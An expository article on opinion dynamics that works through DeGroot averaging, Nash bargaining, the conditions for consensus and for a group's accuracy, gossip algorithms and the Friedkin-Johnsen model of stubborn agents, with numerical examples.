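# Opinion dynamics: how agents who adjust toward their neighbours reach consensus, split or bargain

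## What an opinion model contains

Opinion dynamics is the study of how agents, usually people, revise their opinions after learning the opinions of others, and where the group ends up as they keep doing so. The first models of individual agents came from social psychology in the 1950s and 1960s. Statisticians, physicists, economists and control engineers later took them up and in some cases reinvented them. Most of the field's results concern whether a group reaches agreement and what prevents it. A group can also settle a question by bargaining, in which case its members accept a common outcome but may well go on disagreeing. The mathematics of bargaining started separately, in economics, with a 1950 paper by John Nash.

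### Agents, positions and neighbours

An agent's opinion, or position, is a number (or a point in a space of alternatives) that the agent holds at a given time. In a driving example from *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017), the number might be the speed limit someone thinks appropriate, the speed they believe others drive, or the speed they actually drive. The modeller treats all of these alike, as the quantity that social influence acts on.

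The opinion scale limits which update rules a model can use. Some modellers allow only yes and no, survey researchers often use five or eleven steps, and many theorists use every number between 0 and 1. A rule that averages opinions needs a continuous scale because it can move an agent part of the way towards another opinion, such as a third of the way from 0.4 to 1, and a yes-or-no scale has no values in between. For several issues at once, each agent holds a list of numbers, one per issue.

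Agents respond only to their neighbours, the agents whose positions they see. The pattern of who sees whom is the network. One agent can see another without being seen, as when someone online follows a celebrity who does not follow back. In a complete network, every agent sees every other agent. A more useful example here is a line of three agents, where agent 2 sees both of the others while agents 1 and 3 see only agent 2.

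### One update by hand

An influence weight is the share that one agent's position has in another agent's next position. Each agent has a total weight of 1 to divide between itself and its neighbours. The weight matrix, W, collects these shares in a table, with one row for each agent who listens:

| Listener | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
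| Agent 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the agents start at 0, 0.4 and 1. To find an agent's next position, multiply each current position by the weight in that agent's row and add up:

- Agent 1: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2
- Agent 2: 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.45
- Agent 3: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7

After one round the positions are 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7. In symbols, x(k+1) = Wx(k), where x(k) is the list of positions after k rounds. We can also read the same sum as a set of pulls. Agent 1 sits 0.4 below agent 2 and pulls with weight 0.25, which moves agent 2 down by 0.1. Agent 3 sits 0.6 above agent 2 and moves it up by 0.15, so the net change is +0.05.

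Why averaging, of all things? The social psychologist John French, whose 1956 paper is the usual starting point of the field, derived it from a picture of opposing forces. He wanted a theory of social power, meaning a person's ability to sway a group. The mathematician Frank Harary set out French's postulates in a chapter of Cartwright's collection *Studies in Social Power* (1959). Let B hold opinion b while A, who holds a, tries to win B over. A's pull is proportional to the gap that still separates them. B's opposition is proportional to the distance B has already moved. B stops at the point y where the two balance. If s is the strength of A's pull and r the strength of B's opposition, then

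s(a − y) = r(y − b), and so y = (sa + rb)/(s + r).

B's new opinion is a weighted average, in which A's influence weight is s/(s + r). With equal strengths, B ends up halfway between the two original opinions. The averaging rule therefore follows from two assumptions about proportionality. If people ignored very distant opinions, for example, the pull would no longer grow with the gap and the derivation would fail.

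French kept the weights equal. In his version agent 2 would give one third to each of the three positions and move to 0.467 instead of 0.45. The statistician Morris DeGroot removed that restriction in 1974 and allowed any division of weight. His agents were experts who each assigned a probability to every possible outcome of an experiment and had to agree on a single forecast. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace his idea to an earlier and more laborious proposal, which defined the experts' consensus as the equilibrium of a betting game on horse races. DeGroot's experts don't have to calculate an equilibrium. Each one consults a few trusted colleagues and revises, possibly without any of them ever learning what the whole group thinks.

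In the calculation above, all three agents moved at once, each responding to the others' old positions. A modeller can instead let one pair meet at a time, and then the order of meetings affects the result. With the same starting positions, and with each pair moving to its midpoint, the result is 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 if agents 1 and 2 meet first and agents 2 and 3 second. In the opposite order, the result is 0.35, 0.35, 0.7. In a third option, which the psychologist Robert Abelson introduced in 1964, positions change continuously, at a speed proportional to the weighted gaps between neighbours.

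An update rule can also move agents apart. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) distinguishes three basic responses to a message. For example, suppose a listener at 0.6 hears from someone at 0.2, on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), with 0 as neutral. Under assimilation, which includes averaging, the listener moves down towards 0.2. Under distancing, the listener moves up, away from the speaker. Under what the review calls directional updating, the listener also moves up, because 0.2 is still on the favourable side and the message counts as one more argument in favour. Seeing that someone became more extreme is therefore not enough to tell distancing from directional updating.

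### Settling, agreeing and splitting

Convergence means that every agent's position approaches a fixed value, though it need not reach it. Averaging often brings agents ever closer without closing the gap, so Harary treated members as agreed once their opinions lay within some small threshold of one another. Convergence can fail even with two agents. If each puts its whole weight on the other and they start at 0 and 1, they will swap positions forever.

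Convergence also does not guarantee agreement. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that if agents 1 and 3 in the line network put all their weight on themselves, while agent 2 gives one third of its weight to each agent's position, including its own, then agent 2 settles midway between two neighbours who never move. The group converges to 0, 0.5, 1. Consensus is the special case in which all agents converge to the same position, as these three do at 0.45 with the original weights.

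Fragmentation is convergence to two or more separate clusters. Polarisation is a split into two camps that are far apart. A few groups of six agents illustrate the difference, and *Opinion dynamics* discusses two measures that help quantify it. The effective number of opinions is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the clusters. The spread is the standard deviation of the positions divided by its largest possible value on the scale.

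| Picture | Final positions | Effective number of opinions | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.45 six times | 1 | 0 |
| Fragmentation, three clusters | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Fragmentation, two close clusters | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Polarisation | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One dissenter | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.4 | 0.75 |

The third and fourth groups have the same number of clusters but very different spreads, so counting clusters cannot detect polarisation. Spread alone is also unreliable, because the lone dissenter produces a higher value than three equal clusters do. Researchers agree that consensus and an even split between the extremes are the two ends of the scale, but they have no standard way of ranking what lies between. Social psychologists use "group polarization" differently, for a group that starts out leaning one way and leans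 further the same way after discussion. A group whose members all move to 0.9 from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 has polarised in their sense, but is an extreme consensus in the terms used here.

Abelson cared about these distinctions because the early models kept producing consensus as long as the network was connected, whereas field studies of communities in dispute found two opposed camps. He asked "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" (quoted by Flache and colleagues), and much of the later work has been an attempt to answer that question. The simplest answer is to include stubborn agents, like the two at the ends of the altered line network, but this assumes the lasting disagreement it is meant to explain.

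### Compromise without a change of mind

In the models so far, an agent who moves from 0 to 0.2 now holds the opinion 0.2, but in bargaining an agent can agree to 0.2 and still prefer 0. For example, two flatmates, Ann and Ben, share one thermostat. Ann likes 18 degrees best and Ben likes 22, so these temperatures are their bliss points. Each loses one unit of comfort for every degree away from their bliss point. If they fail to agree, the heating stays off. This is the disagreement outcome, which each finds as bad as being four degrees from their bliss point.

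At a temperature t between 18 and 22, Ann's gain over the disagreement outcome is 4 − (t − 18), or 22 − t. Ben's is 4 − (22 − t), or t − 18. The Nash product is one gain times the other. At 19 degrees it is 3 × 1 = 3, at 20 it is 2 × 2 = 4, and at 21 it is 1 × 3 = 3. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the largest product, here 20 degrees.

Averaging with equal weights would also have brought both flatmates to 20, so the number alone is not enough to tell which process produced it. Two checks can distinguish them. The first is to let Ann set the thermostat on a day when Ben is away. She chooses 20 if she changed her mind and 18 if she only compromised. The second is to change what happens without a deal. If Ben has a small heater of his own, failing to agree is only as bad for him as being two degrees off. His gain falls to t − 20, the product becomes (22 − t)(t − 20), and its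 peak moves to 21 degrees. The bargain shifts in Ben's favour because his fallback has improved, although neither flatmate has learned anything new about temperature. An averaging rule does not include a fallback, so the heater would leave its result at 20.

People may state a position in public that differs from the one they hold in private. *Opinion dynamics* mentions exaggeration during a negotiation as one reason. An observer who records only stated positions may then mistake a negotiating move for a change of opinion.

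The Nash bargaining solution is easy to confuse with a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that in the first version of the story, without Ben's heater, each flatmate secretly writes a temperature on a slip of paper. If the two temperatures match, the heating is set to that temperature, and otherwise it stays off. If both write 19, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because either flatmate would only turn the heating off by writing something else. The same is true of every other temperature from 18 to 22, whereas the bargaining solution is a single temperature.

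Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not start from the product. He asked what two people could reasonably expect from a bargain if both were highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed of each other's tastes, which he acknowledged to be idealisations. He then laid down three conditions:

1. The bargainers do not settle on an outcome if another would leave both better off.
2. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.
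3. If they would choose some outcome from a large set of options, they still choose it when other options disappear.

He also held that the unit for measuring a person's satisfaction is arbitrary, which rules out simply adding the gains. If we count Ann's comfort in units half as large, her gains double. The sum of the two gains was the same at every temperature from 18 to 22, but now it is largest at 18. The product doubles at every temperature and still peaks at 20.

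The product rule follows from these conditions in a few steps. We can choose units so that the outcome with the largest product gives each person a gain of exactly 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the bargainers could mix it with the first outcome by tossing a weighted coin, and some such mixture would have a product above 1, the largest possible. All available outcomes therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line where the gains sum to 2. If the whole square were available, the first two conditions would require the bargainers to select the point (1, 1). The third condition then requires them to select the same point from the outcomes that are actually available. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, later showed that replacing the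 first condition with a requirement that each person gains from the deal gives the same result.

The solution does not always give both sides equal gains. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter their possessions. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigned to the goods, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60.

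A bargain between two people may also be a poor decision for a larger group. Suppose that a third flatmate, Cleo, also likes 18 degrees best, and that Ann and Ben settle on 20 without her. The social cost is the sum of everyone's distances from their bliss points, which is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The lowest possible cost is 0 + 4 + 0 = 4, at 18 degrees. Distortion is the ratio of the actual cost to the lowest possible cost, here 1.5, and is the usual measure for procedures that leave a group's decision to bargaining pairs.

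## Averaging with neighbours and when it ends in agreement

DeGroot's rule applies the same influence weights in every round: x(k+1) = Wx(k). After k rounds the positions are therefore Wᵏx(0), the first opinions multiplied k times by the weight matrix. In the line network with its original weights, the opinions develop as follows:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Gap between highest and lowest |
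|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3875 | 0.45 | 0.5125 | 0.125 |

The gap halves every round, and all three opinions approach 0.45. Other weight matrices produce slower agreement, lasting disagreement or opinions that never settle.

### Connection and cycling

Agreement can fail because some opinions never reach some agents. If two pairs of agents ignore each other, each pair settles on its own value. In a strongly connected network, every agent's opinion reaches every other agent, directly or through intermediaries.

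Strong connection does not prevent cycling, however. The two agents who start at 0 and 1 and swap positions forever have this weight matrix:

| Listener | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 |

Odd powers of W swap the two opinions and even powers leave them unchanged, so Wᵏ does not converge. This happens because an opinion that leaves agent 1 can return to it only after an even number of rounds.

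The general test is whether the network is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the lengths of all its round trips, or cycles. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) compare two networks of three agents, none of whom puts any weight on their own opinion. In both, agent 1 splits its weight between the other two, and agent 2 listens only to agent 1. If agent 3 listens to agent 2, the network has cycles of length two and three, and the opinions converge. If agent 3 listens to agent 1 instead, every cycle has even length. Agents 2 and 3 then hold the same opinion after one round and swap opinions with agent 1 every round, forever.

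A strongly connected network reaches consensus from all starting positions if and only if it is aperiodic. A single agent that puts some weight on its own opinion makes the network aperiodic, because self-weight counts as a cycle of length one. French stated conditions for agreement without proof, and Harary later corrected and proved them.

A group can reach consensus even if some of its members influence nobody, so strong connection is not required. Proskurnikov and Tempo give the exact condition in terms of closed sets of agents, whose members all influence one another, directly or indirectly, and give no weight to outsiders. Opinions converge from every starting point if and only if every closed set is aperiodic. They converge to consensus if and only if there is also just one closed set. When everyone keeps some weight on their own opinion, consensus is guaranteed if and only if at least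 one agent influences all the others, directly or indirectly. The sizes of the positive weights affect only how long agreement takes and which opinion the agents settle on.

Cycling also depends on agents making full jumps at the same moment. In Abelson's version, opinions move continuously and each one always settles at a fixed value. The group agrees if and only if some agent's opinion reaches everyone, directly or through others.

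### Why the gap closes

A weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. The highest opinion in the group therefore never rises and the lowest never falls, so the gap between them cannot grow. This alone does not guarantee agreement, since the two swapping agents stay 1 apart forever.

The gap closes because everyone shares a source. In the line network, all three agents (including agent 2) give agent 2's opinion a weight of 0.5, so half of each new opinion is the same. The other halves can differ by at most half the old gap, so the new gap is at most half the old one.

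In a larger network, there may be no agent whom everyone hears in a single round, but the argument also works over several rounds. The entries of Wᵐ are the weights that the agents' current positions have in one another's positions m rounds later. In a strongly connected, aperiodic network, all these entries are positive once m is large enough. Everyone then gives some common agent a weight of at least c > 0, so m rounds shrink the gap to at most 1 − c times its previous size. Every further m rounds shrink it by at least the same factor, so the gap tends to zero. For the two swapping agents, every power of W has a zero in each column, so they never both give weight to the same agent.

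### How much each first opinion counts

The consensus is a weighted average of the initial opinions, s₁x₁(0) + … + sₙxₙ(0), where the weights add up to 1. The weight sᵢ is agent i's long-run influence, a measure of the social power that interested French.

Golub and Jackson derive s by comparing a group that starts at x(0) with one that starts at Wx(0). Both reach the same consensus, because the second group follows the same process with the first round already done. So sx(0) = sWx(0), and since this holds for any initial opinions, s = sW. This means that s, written as a row, is a left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1. A strongly connected network has only one such eigenvector whose entries sum to 1.

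For the line network, s = sW stands for three equations:

- s₁ = 0.5s₁ + 0.25s₂
- s₂ = 0.5s₁ + 0.5s₂ + 0.5s₃
- s₃ = 0.25s₂ + 0.5s₃

The first and third equations make s₁ and s₃ each half of s₂, so the long-run influences are (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The consensus is 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.45. This weighted average is 0.45 in every row of the table above because each round leaves it unchanged.

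Under French's equal weights, agent 2 gives each opinion a weight of one third, the influences become (2/7, 3/7, 2/7), and the consensus is about 0.457. In both cases the consensus differs from the plain mean of the initial opinions, 0.467, because agent 2 has more than a third of the influence.

In the equations, an agent's long-run influence is the sum of its listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives the agent. Attention from influential agents therefore adds more to an agent's influence, and a single link from one of them can be enough to make the agent influential (Golub 2025, *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*). Google's PageRank ranks web pages by a closely related measure, with links in place of attention.

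Counting an agent's direct listeners can therefore be a misleading way to judge its influence. In a network from Golub and Jackson, the agents stand in a long queue. Suppose each gives a weight of 0.9 to the agent in front and 0.1 to the agent behind, except that the agent at the head, with nobody in front, gives the 0.9 to itself. Each agent then has one-ninth the influence of the agent in front. The agent at the head has a long-run influence of about 0.89, although only one other agent listens to it directly.

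### How long agreement takes

The other eigenvalues of W determine the speed. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some pattern of opinions v satisfies Wv = λv, so that a round of averaging rescales the pattern by λ without changing its shape. The first opinions in the line network are a sum of three such patterns:

(0, 0.4, 1) = 0.45 × (1, 1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, 0, −1) + 0.05 × (1, −1, 1)

Each round multiplies the first pattern by 1, the second by 0.5 and the third by 0. The first pattern is the consensus. After one round, the only disagreement left is the second pattern, in which agents 1 and 3 hold opinions on opposite sides of agent 2's. This disagreement halves every round.

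In general, the slowest disagreement to fade belongs to the second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, where size ignores the sign. After the faster patterns have faded, the number of rounds in which disagreement halves is

h = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|).

The halving time is one round for λ₂ = 0.5, about 7 rounds for 0.9 and about 69 for 0.99. The two swapping agents have eigenvalues 1 and −1, so |λ₂| = 1 and the halving time is infinite.

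Agreement is slow when the parts of a group rarely listen to each other. Suppose two equally large camps start at 0 and 1, and each agent spreads 99% of its weight evenly over its own camp and 1% over the other. Then λ₂ = 0.98, so the gap between the camps takes about 34 rounds to halve. An observer who watched for only ten rounds would see two camps still more than 0.8 apart, and could easily mistake slow consensus for polarisation.

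Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis, in *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging*, limit how slow convergence can be when all links run both ways and agents weight themselves and their neighbours equally. The convergence time grows at most roughly with the cube of the number of agents, and some networks reach that rate. Doubling the size of such a network can make agreement take about eight times as long.

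At the other extreme, agents can reach the exact mean in a few rounds if they follow a suitable schedule. For example, suppose four agents hold 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. In the first round, agents 1 and 2 move to their midpoint, as do agents 3 and 4, so the values become 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. In the second round, agent 1 pairs with agent 3 and agent 2 with agent 4, and all four reach 0.45. *G Method and Finite-Time Consensus* (2025) proves that 2ᵐ agents can do this in m rounds if their network contains the links of an m-dimensional cube. With 1,024 agents, this would take ten rounds.

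### When the links change

The weights can change between rounds, because people do not consult the same colleagues every day and radio links between machines fail. The rule then becomes x(k+1) = W(k)x(k), where W(k) is the weight matrix for round k. The highest opinion still cannot rise and the lowest still cannot fall, but the eigenvalues of a single matrix no longer describe the process.

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*, set out widely used conditions under which the group converges to consensus. All positive weights must stay above some fixed minimum, and so must the weight that each agent gives its own opinion. There must also be a number T such that the links from any T consecutive rounds, taken together, allow some agent's opinion to reach everyone. The network may be disconnected in every round. Under these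 conditions, the gap between opinions shrinks at least exponentially, though Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis show that with one-way links the convergence time can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

Is it enough for the links to keep coming back, without any limit on the wait? Lorenz (2011), in *Convergence to consensus in multiagent systems and the lengths of inter-communication intervals*, presents a counterexample that goes back to the control theorist Luc Moreau. Agent 1 starts at 0, and agents 2 and 3 start at 1. Agent 2 then travels back and forth between the others in ever longer cycles. In cycle s it does the following:

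1. It moves halfway towards agent 1, s times in a row, while agent 1 stays put.
2. It and agent 1 both move to their midpoint.
3. It moves halfway towards agent 3, s times in a row, while agent 3 stays put.
4. It and agent 3 both move to their midpoint.

By the time agent 1 moves to the midpoint between itself and agent 2, the two are so close that its step is only 1/2ˢ⁺¹ of the gap between agents 1 and 3. Agent 3's step is the same fraction of the gap that remains. These fractions shrink so fast that their sum over all cycles is finite. If the process starts with s = 1, the gap between agents 1 and 3 never falls below about 0.33, although each influences the other, through agent 2, infinitely often.

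Lorenz proves that consensus returns if the number of solo moves grows only with the logarithm of the cycle number. The waits still become arbitrarily long, but the fractions decline so slowly that their sum is infinite and the gap closes completely. A bounded wait is therefore sufficient for agreement but not necessary.

Moreau's example relies on one-way influence, since agent 2 moves many times while the agent it is listening to stands still. If influence is always mutual (whenever one agent gives another some weight, it receives some in return) and the minimum weights still apply, opinions always converge without any limit on the wait, and any two agents who keep interacting forever end up with the same opinion. *Exponential convergence of multiagent systems with lack of connection* (2025) proves that groups whose links fail from time to time can still agree under the classical conditions,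 provided the failures are not too severe, and calculates how much the failures slow agreement.

### Meetings in random pairs

In many settings only two agents communicate at a time. Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues (2006) wrote *Randomized Gossip Algorithms* with networks of cheap sensors in mind. Each sensor measures the temperature with some error, and the best estimate is the mean of all the readings, but no central computer collects them. A random sensor wakes up and contacts a random neighbour, and both replace their values with the average of the two.

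Since both agents in a meeting move by the same amount in opposite directions, the sum of all values stays the same. So if the network is connected, the group ends at the mean of the initial opinions, regardless of who meets whom. In the line network, the two orders of meetings led to different positions (0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.35, 0.35, 0.7), but both sets add up to 1.4, and the agents converge to 0.467 from either one.

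Although the meetings are random, the average weight matrix determines how fast opinions converge. If agents 1 and 2 meet half the time and agents 2 and 3 the other half, this matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.75 and 0.25. Because the second-largest is 0.75, the expected sum of squared distances from the mean falls by at least a quarter per meeting. Boyd and colleagues therefore choose the contact probabilities that minimise the second-largest eigenvalue.

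If only one of the two agents moves, the mean changes. When an agent at 0 moves halfway toward an agent who stays at 1, the pair's mean rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The group still reaches consensus with probability 1 as long as some agent's opinion can reach everyone, but the opinion they agree on now depends on the order of the meetings.

*The Asynchronous DeGroot Dynamics* (Elboim, Peres and Peretz, 2022) studies a related process in which one agent at a time, at random moments, adopts the average opinion of its neighbours. Here a connected network is enough for consensus, and opinions can't cycle forever. The two agents who kept swapping opinions now agree as soon as one of them adopts the other's, and they are equally likely to agree on 0 or on 1.

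Chance matters less in larger networks. The expected consensus is the weighted average s₁x₁(0) + … + sₙxₙ(0), as in DeGroot's model. The variance of the consensus is at most the largest number of neighbours any agent has, divided by the number of links, if links run both ways, agents weight their neighbours equally and opinions lie between −1 and 1. For 1,000 agents in a ring, the variance is at most 2/1,000, so the standard deviation is at most 0.045.

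Elboim and colleagues also find that the starting opinions strongly affect speed. In networks with two-way links, the expected time to near-agreement grows no faster than a power of the number of agents. If the starting opinions are independent random draws and nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbours, it grows only as a power of the logarithm of that number of agents. Intuitively, this is because an agent's neighbourhood then contains a fair sample of the whole group's opinions. If everyone on one side of the network starts at zero and everyone on the other side starts at one, information has to cross the whole network before the agents can nearly agree.

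### When the consensus is accurate

Agents can agree and still be wrong. Golub and Jackson suppose that the question has a true answer and that each agent's first opinion equals it plus an independent error, which is zero on average. In a large group, an outsider who could average all the first opinions would get very close to the truth. Golub and Jackson ask whether agents who only average with their neighbours also get close to it.

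Averaging is a reasonable response to new information only in the first round. If the errors in agents' initial opinions follow a normal distribution and agents weight each source by its precision, the first update matches Bayes's rule. After that, agents hear the same information again through different routes and treat it as new. In the line network, agent 2's second opinion already includes agent 1's first one, so agent 1 treats part of its own opinion as new information. People make similar mistakes in network experiments.

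Even so, the group can be accurate. If all errors have variance σ², the consensus has variance σ²(s₁² + … + sₙ²). The sum in brackets is at most the largest influence, because the influences add up to 1, and at least the square of the largest influence. It therefore goes to zero exactly when the largest influence does. Golub and Jackson call a group wise if its consensus approaches the truth as the group grows, and they show that this happens if and only if the influence of its most influential member approaches zero. Members need not have equal influence, so the double counting is harmless as long as it does not concentrate on anyone.

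If all links run both ways and agents weight their neighbours equally, an agent's long-run influence is its number of neighbours divided by the sum of all agents' neighbour counts. The group can then be inaccurate only if some agents have disproportionately many neighbours. Suppose one agent, the hub, is linked to everyone, and the others are linked only to the hub. If all n agents also count themselves as neighbours, the hub's influence is n/(3n − 2), which approaches one third instead of zero as the group grows.

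More generally, suppose that each follower gives a leader the weight a and keeps the rest, while the leader gives all followers together the weight b, evenly divided, and keeps the rest. The leader's equation is s₁ = (1 − b)s₁ + a(1 − s₁), which gives

s₁ = a/(a + b).

The leader's influence does not depend on the number of followers. If a and b are both 0.1, it is one half in a group of ten and in a group of ten million. In a large group the followers' errors cancel out, so if the leader's first estimate is 0.2 too high, the consensus will be about 0.1 too high. Having the followers listen less to the leader does not help if the leader also listens less to them in the same proportion. With a and b both at 0.001, the leader's influence is still one half. The consensus approaches the truth as the group grows only if a becomes small relative to b.

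A small group can have the same effect as a single leader. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if, after some number of rounds, everyone outside it gives it at least some fixed share of their weight, directly or indirectly. If a prominent group stays small while the population grows, the consensus does not approach the truth. Golub's later essay states the converse, that the consensus does approach the truth as the population grows if no such group exists. It is hard to check whether one exists because the definition allows any number of rounds. No one has yet found a condition that is both exact and easy to interpret.

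Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together guarantee accuracy. The first, balance, is that small groups may not receive disproportionately more weight from the rest than they give back, which rules out the dominant leader. The second is that small groups above some minimum size must give a certain share of their weight to the wider population. This rules out the queue, in which the agents near the head listen almost entirely to one another.

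Quick agreement is no sign of accuracy. Golub and Jackson give examples of all four combinations:

| | Accurate in a large group | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Everyone weights everyone equally | Everyone listens to one agent |
| Slow | Everyone keeps most weight and spreads the rest evenly | Everyone keeps most weight and gives the rest to one agent |

Later work changes some of the assumptions. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) lets agents weight their neighbours by popularity. Giving popular neighbours extra weight tends to make a group less accurate, and reducing their weight helps restore accuracy. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) considers groups in which many members start without an opinion. The weight of an informed agent's opinion depends on how many agents are closer to it than to any other informed agent, and on how many neighbours those agents have.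 A network that would be wise if everyone started with an opinion can use only a fraction of the available information when many do not.

The result is also fragile if some agents do not follow the rule. A leader who stops listening has b = 0 and an influence of 1, so the whole group converges to the leader's first opinion, however little weight each follower gives it. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) proposes a simple rule meant to withstand such deviations. Agents stay where they are if they are within a small distance ε of their neighbours' average, and otherwise move only to the nearest edge of that band. With ε = 0.05, an agent at 0.6 whose neighbours average 0.2 would move to 0.25, and an agent at 0.23 would not move.

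## Agents who hold on to their first opinion

In DeGroot's model, an agent uses its first opinion once. After that, the opinion survives only as an ingredient in the group's mixed opinions, the agent's own included. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, proposed that people come back to it in every round. Each agent averages the current opinions with its influence weights, as before, and then mixes the result with its own first opinion:

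xᵢ(k+1) = λᵢ × (agent i's weighted average in round k) + (1 − λᵢ) × xᵢ(0).

λᵢ is the agent's susceptibility. An agent with λᵢ = 1 follows DeGroot's rule, and one with λᵢ = 0 never changes its opinion. The rule for the whole group is x(k+1) = ΛWx(k) + (I − Λ)x(0), where Λ is a table with the susceptibilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I has ones on the diagonal instead.

With a susceptibility of 0.5 for everyone, the line network develops as follows:

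| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.425 | 0.819 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.425 | 0.811 | 0.672 |
| Limit | 0.142 | 0.425 | 0.808 | 0.667 |

The agents settle quickly, but a third of the disagreement is all they ever lose.

### Where the opinions settle

If the opinions settle at x\*, one more round leaves them unchanged, so x\* = ΛWx\* + (I − Λ)x(0). Moving the x\* terms to one side gives (I − ΛW)x\* = (I − Λ)x(0), and therefore

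x\* = (I − ΛW)⁻¹(I − Λ)x(0).

The matrix in front of x(0) contains the weight of each first opinion in each final one. For the line network it is:

| Final opinion of | Weight on agent 1's first opinion | Weight on agent 2's | Weight on agent 3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.708 | 0.25 | 0.042 |
| Agent 2 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Agent 3 | 0.042 | 0.25 | 0.708 |

Agent 1 ends at 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.042 × 1 = 0.142. Agent 3 has no direct influence on agent 1, but its first opinion still has a much weaker effect through agent 2.

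Friedkin measures an agent's influence by the average of its column, which here gives 0.292, 0.417 and 0.292, compared with 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 under DeGroot's rule. Attachment to first opinions makes influence more equal because it limits how far any opinion spreads. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that Friedkin's measure approaches DeGroot's as the susceptibility shared by all agents rises to 1, and that PageRank is a special case. In Google's original algorithm, a web surfer follows a link with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to a random page, which is equivalent to a susceptibility of 0.85.

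The amount of disagreement that survives depends on both the network and the agents' susceptibility. When all agents have the same susceptibility λ, a pattern of disagreement that DeGroot's rule would multiply by μ every round settles at (1 − λ)/(1 − λμ) times its original size. In the line network, the gap between agents 1 and 3 has μ = 0.5, so at λ = 0.9 only 18% of it remains. The two camps that gave each other 1% of their weight had μ = 0.98, so at the same susceptibility they permanently keep 85% of their gap. Mild attachment to initial opinions therefore has little effect in a well-mixed group but can preserve most of the gap between two separate camps.

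### When the limit exists

Let e(k) be the difference between the opinions in round k and x\*. Subtracting the equation for x\* from the update rule gives e(k+1) = ΛWe(k). After each update, an agent with some attachment to its first opinion (λᵢ < 1) has an error of at most λᵢ times the largest error in the group before the update. This reduction reaches the agents who listen to that agent one round later, and then their listeners. So if every agent is attached to its first opinion or hears from an attached agent, directly or through others, all errors shrink to zero. The limit exists and is unique, because repeated updates would shrink the difference between two limits to zero but also leave it unchanged, so the difference must be zero.

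If some agents have no attachment to their first opinions and hear from no one who does, they listen only to one another and follow DeGroot's rule. The matrix I − ΛW then has no inverse, so the formula fails. Proskurnikov and Tempo prove that the whole group still converges if and only if these agents do, and their first opinions then help to determine the limit. In the simplest case without convergence, two agents swap opinions forever. If they start at 0 and 1 but have a little attachment, with susceptibilities of 0.9, they settle at 0.474 and 0.526.

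*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) restates the result that, in a strongly connected network, one agent with any attachment to its first opinion is enough for opinions to settle. But if only one agent is attached, everyone ends up at that agent's first opinion. In the line network, if agent 1 has a susceptibility of 0.99 and the others 1, all three drift to 0 instead of settling at DeGroot's consensus of 0.45. Their distance from 0 halves only about every 280 rounds, so after 20 rounds the group seems to have agreed on roughly 0.43. If agent 2 is the attached one, the group drifts to 0.4 about twice as fast, because agent 2 has twice the long-run influence. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, study how convergence time depends on where the stubborn agents are and how stubborn they are.

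### Agents who never move

A fully stubborn agent has a susceptibility of 0, so it never changes its opinion. A single such agent draws all the others to its position, provided they have no attachment to their own first opinions and hear from it directly or indirectly. Two stubborn agents with different positions make consensus impossible. The others then settle at weighted averages of the two stubborn positions, and their own first opinions have no effect on where they end up.

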